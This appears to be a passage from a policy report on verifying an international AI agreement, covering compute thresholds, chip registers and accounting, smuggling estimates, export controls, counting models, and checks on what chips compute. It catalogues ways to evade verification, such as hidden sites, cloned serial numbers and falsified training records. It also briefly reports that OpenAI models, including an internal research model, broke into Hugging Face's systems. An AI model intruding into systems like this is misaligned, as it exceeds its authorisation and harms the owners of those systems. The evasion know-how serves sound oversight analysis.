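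Companies can also divide the work. Suppose company A trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights, and company B continues the training with another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as one developer, giving a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Without a partnership, B could treat A's model as a free resource and declare only its own share. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators close part of this loophole by counting anything the same developer released openly in roughly the previous six months. The EU guidelines appear to include A's compute in the total for B's model even if the companies have no connection. This is the safer rule for an international agreement, since two companies can easily co-operate without a formal partnership.

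### The case for keeping thresholds

Supporters of thresholds concede most of these weaknesses. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a threshold should only select models for closer examination, and that the law must include a way to update it. A threshold used this way has advantages that other measures lack. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, outsiders have some ways to check it afterwards, and the high cost of large runs keeps universities and small companies out of scope.

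Erben and colleagues write that companies have generally used efficiency gains to build more capable models rather than to use less compute. The largest training runs should therefore still produce many of the most advanced models, even if smaller runs match last year's models. They propose reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the largest known run. They also note that the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if its abilities warrant them.

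Erben's group notes that thresholds would become useless for prevention if companies stopped training larger base models and instead improved existing ones with later training that uses little compute. In 2025 the group saw no sign of this. It would also have regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. This could expose a false declaration, but it could equally lead investigators to a company that had found a better method.

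The strongest reason to keep compute thresholds is that they can apply before there is a model for officials to test. A developer must set aside chips for a large training run weeks before it begins. If the developer declares the run when it sets aside the chips, a government or a rival can ask questions while the plans can still change.

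## Counting chips and finding undeclared ones

A government that wants to ask about a training run before it starts has to know which clusters could carry it out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from MIRI, would require each state to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and the network links between them. Each state would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the treaty's technical body had certified its destruction, so that a state could not write chips off and then repair them.

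MIRI's list does not include owners. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a registry that does, with an update at every sale, and judge that governments could set one up in under a year. An entry that combined the two proposals might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Type | H100 | Manufacturer's records |
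| Number | 20,000, with identifiers | Random sample of chips |
| Owner and user | Company A, rented to company B | Invoices and rental contracts |
| Site | Coordinates and building plan | Satellite images, visits |
| Links | One network joining all the chips | Inspection of the cabling |
| Status | 18,500 running, 1,000 stored, 500 broken | Power use, destruction certificates |

Inspectors could quickly check the whole entry against the site's power use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, so 18,500 running chips should draw about 22 megawatts. A site that drew 40 megawatts could be running another 15,000 chips. Inspectors would need to know the type of chip first, because newer chips do much more work per watt.

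### The balance

National totals can go through much the same calculation that nuclear inspectors use for uranium:

expected stock = opening stock + chips received − chips retired − chips shipped out

Suppose a state starts the year with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, receives 400,000, retires 50,000 and ships 30,000 abroad. It should end the year with 1,320,000. Inspectors count 1,290,000, so 30,000, or 2.3%, are missing. At 40% of peak speed, the missing chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 96 days.

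Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect. Uranium inspectors must allow for measurement error, but chips can be counted exactly and have serial numbers, so a well-kept register would show which ones were missing. If 30,000 were missing, the state might prove that 12,000 were in transit on the day of the count and that 5,000 had gone back to the manufacturer as faulty. That would leave 13,000 unexplained, which would need about 220 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors should count each type of chip separately and convert to H100-equivalents only at the end. Otherwise, a small disagreement over one type's speed could look like a missing cluster.

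The number of chips received is the most useful figure because the sellers also have a record of it. According to MIRI, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate production of the specialized memory that AI chips need. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that can make the chips. If sellers report delivering 430,000 chips to a state that declares 400,000, inspectors can spot the discrepancy before they visit.

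Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 processors, 37% of the imports, would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. Nvidia's count revealed the gap but did not establish where the missing processors were.

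Customs records allow a similar comparison between countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The Chinese figure is probably more accurate because selling these chips is legal in China, so importers there had less reason to misreport them.

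This method is weaker for chips that a state makes itself. Huawei's sales to Chinese customers don't cross a border, and no foreign company has the invoices. Inspectors would need access to the factories. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests estimating a factory's maximum output from its floor space and number of chip-making machines. For now the gap is fairly small. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's worldwide shipments, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

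### Counting at declared sites

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check the register that needs no new technology. States report the data centres that contain AI chips, and inspectors visit them and look for a random sample of the listed chips. If 30,000 of 1,320,000 listed chips were missing, a sample of 130 from across the country would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would need many more visits to establish how many were missing.

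The sample works only if owners cannot move chips between sites ahead of the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest cameras pointed at the chips and joint monitoring of the exits, as at the missile plant in Votkinsk. They also want states to gather their chips into fewer buildings. MIRI's draft requires this for clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents, whose owners would still own their chips but use them remotely. This would be inconvenient for a university laboratory, but companies that rent computing power already work this way.

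Reading serial numbers off the equipment is not enough. In written testimony to the US House science committee in 2025, Gregory Allen cited smugglers who were warned of an inspection and copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other equipment. A stronger check would use the private key in each H100, a secret number that the chip can use to sign messages. An inspector could send a random message to each chip in the sample and compare the signature with the manufacturer's records.

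### Chips that show where they are

The same key can be used to check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem further away. Using several servers can narrow down the area, though not to a particular building.

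To cheat, someone could extract the key from a chip in Shanghai and install it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would then reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect their keys from a capable state with physical access to the chips. In 2024 they estimated that location checks of this kind would take two to four years to develop. A separate secure processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof box, might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. The owner can also disconnect a chip. Inspectors would know that it had stopped replying, but they would have to go and look for it.

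The US Chip Security Act, which is close to becoming law, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century.

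The industry has been inconsistent about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track where processors are for US government audits.

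The bill may still produce weak checks. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method, which could be periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that unless inspections are random or at very short notice, the owner can move the evidence before the auditors arrive. The arms-control record supports this objection, which Congress could fix by changing one word in the bill.

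A treaty would need wider coverage than the American bill offers. The bill leaves out chips in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing capacity is, and chips that Huawei makes for Chinese customers. China would also be unlikely to accept an American company's software that sent reports to American officials. It would want to inspect the mechanism, and the United States would want to inspect any mechanism on Huawei's chips.

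### Searching for sites that nobody declared

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by how much co-operation each needs. A state can use satellites, energy monitoring, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers without the other side's permission. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the host's consent. Location tracking and automatic reports from chips depend on chipmakers.

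Wasil and colleagues also suggest a way around each method. A state could build a data centre underground and pump its heat into a lake, put one inside a power station, or buy chips through shell companies. Combining these methods of evasion is harder, because an underground data centre next to a lake still needs chips that someone sold and staff who might reveal it.

Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on the chips rather than the buildings. The missing 30,000 H100s could be spread over six sites, each drawing 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres around the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so none of the six would stand out. The sites could still train one model together, and a state that was breaking a treaty would probably accept the extra time and cost of training this way.

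It is uncertain how small a site outsiders can find. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that looking for buildings might reveal sites with more than 50,000 chips. MIRI's draft, which Scher co-wrote, says that intelligence services can probably locate sites with around 10,000. It describes detection as unclear at 1,000 chips and potentially quite difficult below 100. These are informed guesses, and no one seems to have tested them by hiding a data centre and asking analysts to find it.

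MIRI turns these guesses into a timetable in Appendix D. Domestic authorities and foreign verifiers would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP soonest. The table shows how long the smallest cluster in each band would take to reach that limit, and which methods MIRI rates as very useful to foreign verifiers.

| H100-equivalents | Located by | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Very useful methods |
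|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours | Satellites, power monitoring, inspections, sales records, whistleblowers |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Inspections, sales records, whistleblowers, black-market monitoring |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days | Inspections, sales records, whistleblowers, black-market monitoring |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years | Sales records, whistleblowers, black-market monitoring |

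These times assume 8-bit numbers and 50% of peak speed. With 16-bit numbers at 40% of peak, they would be two and a half times as long. Either way, the deadlines are well chosen, since most clusters would come under monitoring before they could complete a forbidden run. The very largest clusters are exceptions, because 100,000 H100s could reach the limit in under three hours. For those clusters, mandatory reports from owners would have to be in place already. MIRI also rates these reports as very useful at every size in the table.

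Appendix D of the treaty contradicts Article V, which gives states 120 days to register all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. The appendix allows two years for the smallest of these, which looks more realistic. MIRI also wants governments to start tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents on their own territory before the treaty takes effect.

Satellites and power monitoring are of little use for finding smaller clusters, so detection depends heavily on informants. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three of them shared $83 million after revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The US Senate has passed a bill offering the same percentages to people who report chip smuggling, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An engineer in a secret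 government programme would be taking a much greater risk than a bank employee, and there would be no fine from which to pay a reward. MIRI hopes that widespread fear of AI would persuade such people to come forward.

### What outsiders can estimate today

Until there is a register, a government has to compare any declaration with outside estimates. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. An estimate from last winter is already of limited use, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Google's TPUs alone added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a world total of just over 15 million in January.

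China's total is particularly uncertain. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at 4.6 million H100-equivalents now and 8.8 million in 2027, ServerNews reports. Those figures include smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. The institute puts the rented chips at about 1 million now and expects them to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives lower figures, possibly for a different date. One ChinaTalk analyst got about 2.7 million by adding up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling and rented capacity. Another got 2.8 million by working from the computing that Chinese AI services need.

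The two ChinaTalk analysts did not share their results beforehand, so the agreement is encouraging, but it may be partly luck. The second estimate assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, from a plausible range of 10 to 30%. For the same workload, that range would imply a total of between 1.9 million H100-equivalents (at 30%) and 5.6 million (at 10%).

Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty about how many chips are in China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

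Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents from indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a central estimate of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI puts at 10 to 80% (a footnote gives 10 to 60%).

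Other estimates are similar but not independent. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. It built on work by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank whose researchers had searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Epoch AI based its model of the dealers partly on the same work. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

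### How small a gap matters

How accurate a chip count must be depends on the treaty's training limit. The table shows how many hidden H100s, running at 40% of peak, could reach various limits within a year, and their share of the 1,320,000 in the worked example.

| Training limit | Hidden H100s needed | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 6% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | 0.6% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 0.06% |
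| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 0.006% |

Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips spans about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than 16 times the number needed for even the highest limit, so outside estimates alone could not support any of these limits. They can still expose a grossly false declaration. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so a declared total of 600,000 for that date would be hard to believe. But an honest total could have been anywhere from 1.5 million to 2.8 million.

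The balance, with its 2.3% gap, would be accurate enough for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. For a limit of 10²⁶, inspectors would have to explain nearly three-quarters of the missing chips. For MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, no national inventory is likely to be accurate enough, because the 80 chips needed to train a model at the limit in a year would fit in one small room. MIRI's limit would still serve a purpose, since a state with 80 hidden chips could train only one such model a year, but verifiers would have to tolerate some small violations and concentrate on hidden stocks large enough to train something much more capable.

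### Chips in other countries

Even a perfect register of Chinese sites would omit the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which make up more than a fifth of China's total according to the Institute for Progress's figures. The US Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 restricts this renting. Suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives a company headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit applies worldwide and is equivalent to about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

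The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and access through intermediaries. It can apply to chips already installed if the data centre later takes on a Chinese customer. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead.

Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also adds a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

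At 40% of peak, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so one data centre just below the threshold is a minor concern. However, a company could rent 700 chips from each of 20 providers and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven months, ignoring communication delays between sites. The rule adds up capacity across data centres that share workloads, which should cover this case, but each provider might not know about the chips rented from the others.

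The rule is an export control, but it will generate some of the records a register needs on who uses which chips and where. Malaysia is also starting to collect such data. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI processor imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. An agreement could build on this by having the host country declare the chips and the customer's home country declare what the customer rents, using the same identifiers. Each chip would count once in the world total, under the host country.

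If Malaysia then declared 5,000 chips rented to a Chinese company and China declared 3,000, inspectors would know to ask about the difference. In an agreement between only the United States and China, inspectors would have no Malaysian declaration to compare with China's. Washington would have its licence records, but Beijing would have no equivalent for American companies' data centres abroad and would probably ask for one.

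## Counting models when their files can be copied

Models are harder to count than rented chips, which a register can list once each. A company can copy and alter a model's files, so a government that declares 12 models tells its rival little until the two governments agree on what counts as one model.

### One training run, six counts

Suppose a company spends 90 days on one main training run. Every 12 hours it saves the current weights as a checkpoint, so that engineers can go back if something fails, and it ends up with 180 checkpoints. The company fine-tunes the last checkpoint in three ways, to make a chatbot, a coding model and a research assistant for its own staff. It also distils the chatbot into two smaller models that are cheaper to run. It sells all of these models except the research assistant, and on a busy afternoon 3,000 copies are running.

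| What counts as a model | Count | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 1 | How often the company has made a very large investment of computing |
| Saved checkpoint | 180 | Almost nothing, since the number depends on a software setting |
| Fine-tuned version | 3 | How many purposes the company has adapted the model for |
| Distilled model | 2 | How many cheaper versions exist |
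| Released product | 4 | What any customer can already see |
| Copy running at once | 3,000 | The scale of use that afternoon |

The company could honestly report any of the six figures. The European Commission's guidelines for the EU's AI Act count models in a way that comes close to the first. They treat the large pre-training run, which builds a model's general abilities, as the model's starting point, and everything the same developer does to it afterwards as part of the same model. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers distil models, merge the weights of several, or store weights in shorter number formats (quantisation), which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Under this rule the company has one model, or perhaps three. If the two small models were trained from scratch on the chatbot's outputs, each arguably had its own pre-training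 run.

In an arms-control agreement, the rule would let a developer keep training the same weights for years, use ten times the original compute, and still declare one model. Negotiators could close this loophole by also applying the Commission's one-third rule for outside companies to the original developer. A model declared at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then need a new entry when its total training compute reached 4 × 10²⁶ and another at about 5.3 × 10²⁶.

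### Why nobody can count the copies

Inspectors who find a model's file in a data centre cannot rule out copies elsewhere. American inspectors counting Russian missiles did not have this problem, because a missile they found at its base could not also be somewhere else.

A model with one trillion parameters (or weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A 10-gigabit link carries 10¹⁰ bits per second, so it can send the file in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The file also fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors who find five copies therefore know only that at least five exist.

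Running the model is much harder to hide. The operator has to load the weights into the chips' memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. The weights alone fill 12.5 H100s, so each running copy needs at least 13, plus some memory for the text it is processing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, puts the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, so 13 would have cost roughly $400,000. A thousand stored copies would fit in a cabinet of drives, but running them all at once would take 13,000 H100s, which would draw about 16 megawatts.

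Limiting how widely someone uses a model therefore means limiting their chips. Inspectors who have counted 100,000 H100s can estimate that at most about 7,700 copies of this model can run on them at once. An operator can exceed that maximum by storing the weights at half a byte each, which usually loses some quality but needs only seven H100s per copy, or by keeping part of the model in ordinary computer memory and accepting very slow answers. The number of copies is also a poor measure of how much work a model is doing, because one copy can serve many users at once, so it is better to count the chips assigned to the model.

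The 16 H100s that anyone could keep unmonitored under MIRI's draft have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run one copy of the trillion-parameter model. This fits the draft's aim of preserving the use of existing AI. Its monitors would first determine whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. An agreement that banned the use of a particular model would need a much lower limit, and its monitors would have to find clusters small enough to fit in an office.

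### What a fingerprint of the weights can show

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, often 256 bits long, that identifies the file. The same file always gives the same code. If someone changes one weight in a trillion, the code changes completely, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a different file that has the same code. Nor can anyone reconstruct the weights from the code, so a company can give the code to a rival without handing over the model.

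Suppose a developer declares a model's fingerprint in January, and testers measure the model's hacking ability in June. The testers first compute the fingerprint themselves, which takes about 17 minutes if their server processes a gigabyte per second. If the codes match, they are testing the file that the developer declared. Inspectors at a data centre could check in the same way whether a file on its servers is the one that the testers approved. (The technique can also fix the contents of a whole declaration.)

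A matching fingerprint does not rule out other copies or show that the file is the developer's real model. A developer could declare the fingerprint of a weaker model, or of a terabyte of random numbers, and keep the important weights elsewhere. Testers would discover the random numbers as soon as they tried to run the file, but a weaker model would be much harder to expose.

Fingerprints also change too easily to define what counts as one model. If someone adds 0.0001 to a single weight, the model will behave almost exactly as before but have a new fingerprint. A party could use this to make one model count as a thousand, or to get a banned model past inspectors who only compared fingerprints with a list. To decide whether two files are versions of the same model, inspectors would need access to both, so that they could compare the weights or the answers each version gives to the same questions.

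Honest companies would also produce mismatches, because they often compress a model before offering it to customers. Declaring a fingerprint for every version in use, along with the fingerprint of the version it came from, would solve this. An unlisted file on a server would then need an explanation, as would a missile whose number was not on New START's lists.

### What existing registers count

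China regularly publishes totals for AI services rather than models. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing procedure, and local offices had registered another 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These procedures cover services for the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Local offices register applications that simply call a model somebody else has filed.

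ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that China's totals for registered generative AI services match neither the number of models in the country nor the number of companies. Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* explains that national filing applies to models that a company has developed, fine-tuned or deployed independently. If ten companies each put the same downloaded model on their own servers and offered it to the public, the register could gain ten entries for one set of weights.

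The national total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and has since grown by two-thirds. That growth reflects the many products Chinese companies are launching, but it doesn't measure how many new models they have trained. Applications must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. This rule would be worth copying in an international agreement because it lets an outsider trace a product back to a model.

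Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The developer must generally keep documents on the model's design, training, computing and energy use, and give them to the AI Office on request, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, according to its *Article 52* page. This list is the closest thing in these laws to an official model count.

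Under the EU's one-third rule, the number of models in Europe depends partly on how much developers tell each other about training compute. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify another developer's model, which took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. This is well below a third of the original compute, so the modification does not create a new model. But if the original developer keeps its figure secret and the company cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead set the cutoff at a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same modification then normally creates a new model, which the company must report.

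California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used a fixed threshold. Pistillo and colleagues note that it would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model separately if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. For an original model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the EU's threshold of one-third of the original compute is more than three times as high. Neither threshold would catch every important change. For example, the later training that made DeepSeek's R1 much better at reasoning would normally have stayed below the EU's threshold if a different company had done it. However, the Commission treats the one-third figure only as an indication, and its underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly.

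Researchers have also proposed national registries designed for oversight. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), Gillian Hadfield and others suggested registering models above a threshold of size and capability, near or slightly above the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield also worked on, proposes a fuller registry that would record each model's architecture, size, training compute and data. These details are more useful than the number of entries. If an entry gives the number of active weights and training tokens, an inspector can recalculate the declared compute in a minute.

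### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these registers cover only models that a company offers to someone, but unreleased models can also cause trouble. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

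China's filing system would generally not cover such a model because, according to Sabio, it leaves out systems used only by a company's own staff. The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would receive reports before public deployment, so a model never deployed publicly could stay off it indefinitely.

The EU's rules on in-house models are less clear. The AI Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission considers a model to have reached the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An in-house model that screens job applicants in Paris would probably meet this test, while one that only suggests experiments to researchers probably would not. A model that writes most of the code for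 a commercial product is harder to classify. Andrš warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts every model they keep in-house.

A treaty should explicitly cover unreleased models, since a company's most capable model is often one of them. The duty to declare a model should begin when training begins, whatever the company plans to do with it. The EU already requires early notice of large training runs, so extending the duty to purely internal models would change who has to report more than how they report.

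An undeclared internal model is harder to find because it has no customers to notice it, although its training will have occupied a large cluster and some employees must know about it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing an independent evaluator inside each leading laboratory, with continuing access to its training systems. An evaluator with that access could compare the declared models with the company's own records. Chinese rules currently give outside evaluators no such role, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express, though regulators can inspect training data and algorithms.

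### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A declaration describing such a model is unusually easy to check, because a rival can download the file, compute its fingerprint, count the parameters and test what the model can do. But nobody can realistically count the copies. Zhao writes that developers have little ability to withdraw a model once others have downloaded it. He also notes that publishing weights may not clearly count as providing a public service under China's rules, so a widely used model could escape duties that would apply to a small chatbot.

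The EU exempts some openly released models from part of its paperwork, but not models with systemic risk, whose developers still have to notify the Commission.

MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both training runs exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek and OpenAI have published the models' weights. The treaty could stop anyone from repeating those runs, but the models would remain available to anyone who had kept a copy.

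Open models also make a low count misleading. A state could download a foreign model, fine-tune it for military use and still truthfully declare that it had never carried out a large training run. But if every state that used the model had to list it, the world total would include the same training run dozens of times. It would be better for the original developer's state to declare the model once. Other states could then declare any further training above an agreed amount, and the chips they used to run the resulting model.

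### Declarations that copying does not spoil

The most informative model declaration is a list of large training runs, including abandoned ones, with the dates, clusters and compute of each. A training run uses chip time, which nobody can copy, so copying the finished model doesn't affect the accounting. The cluster in the opening example can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. If its owner lists runs totaling 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a year, inspectors can ask how the remaining 9 × 10²⁶ was used.

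For each run, the developer could then list the versions it uses or sells, their fingerprints and where each came from. Small differences between versions would matter less if negotiators borrowed SALT II's practice of counting missiles by type. If one version passed a dangerous threshold in tests of an ability such as hacking, every version from the same training run would count as having that ability. This would overstate the danger of some harmless versions, and companies would complain, but it would remove the incentive to present a slightly altered file as a new and untested model.

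The number of chips assigned to running each declared model is also useful, since inspectors can compare it with the hardware. A declared number of stored copies has very little value, because one undeclared copy on a pocket-sized drive would make it false.

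## Checking what declared chips were used for

Suppose the owner of the 100,000 H100s declares that after its 90-day training run, the chips spent the other 275 days of the year serving users. Inspectors need evidence that the chips served users and did nothing else, because a company could serve users all day and still train a secret model on the spare capacity.

### Snapshots of the weights

Many later proposals build on a scheme from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind). It has four steps:

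1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip pauses the work and copies the weights in the chip's memory. The chip keeps a fingerprint of the copy where the owner cannot change it, and the owner stores the copy itself.
2. The owner keeps a record of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask for the record of the run behind each one.
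4. On a small cluster that both sides trust, they re-run a few short stretches of the record, from one checkpoint to the next, and see whether they arrive at nearly the same weights. An exact match is unlikely because tiny hardware differences make even two honest runs drift apart.

The scheme needs few inspections to catch a large run. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days. If a secret run occupies 10,000 of the 100,000 chips for a month, about 95% of those 10,000 will hold at least one snapshot of it. A randomly chosen chip then has a 9.5% chance of holding evidence, so inspectors who check 24 randomly chosen chips have a better than 90% chance of finding some.

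Smaller runs in a larger stockpile take more work to detect. Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to examine 232,000 chips a year to catch a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP in a worldwide stockpile of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 active IAEA inspectors in 2021.

Shavit acknowledged that an owner might construct a false record that produces the right fingerprint, and that other researchers had already defeated early versions of the re-running test. One defence is to make the owner commit to the data and settings before training starts and before anyone knows when the snapshots will be taken. But it is unclear how to apply this to reinforcement learning, because much of the training data is generated during the run.

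There was also no dependable way to tell training from unrelated work such as climate modelling. Until one existed, Shavit would have let owners keep some chips out of the scheme, though the scheme could then guarantee nothing about them. Chips that serve users are easier to check because every snapshot should match a finished model on the owner's list.

### Re-running samples of the declared work

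Baker and colleagues extend re-running to chips that serve users. Inspectors would choose stored requests at random, run them through the declared model again and compare the new answers with the declared ones. If 1% of the declared answers were false, 300 re-runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one false answer, however many requests the company had handled. The company would have to store its users' requests, so both it and its users would want strict limits on what inspectors could learn.

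Baker and colleagues list further tests that make a false record of a training run harder to construct. For instance, inspectors can require random starting weights and a random data order, or check whether each checkpoint has memorised the data used just before it was saved. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and new forms of deception may get past them.

Even a perfect re-run confirms only what the owner declared. To rule out undeclared work, inspectors would have to compare the computing that the declared work needed with the total the chips performed. If the chips performed 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in those 275 days and the declared requests needed only 6 × 10²⁶, a third of the work is missing from the declaration. Baker and colleagues call this comparison compute accounting. An owner could hide undeclared work by making the declared work look more demanding than it was,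 and they consider some forms of this difficult to detect.

The total is also hard to measure from outside. A chip may run at anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of its peak speed, and the number of operations it performs can't be calculated simply from its power consumption.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues combine these ideas into six layers of verification, drawing on 18 interviews with experts. The layers cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Each layer, if fully developed, is meant to verify compliance without the others.

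| Layer | What it does | What it assumes | What remains to be built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the models, data and code they ran | The features withstand an owner with physical access, and rivals trust the chip's makers | Open, well-tested security designs, and their adoption in leading chips |
| Network taps | Devices log a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The data are unencrypted, or the owner shares the keys | Taps for the fastest links, and a method of analysing the logs |
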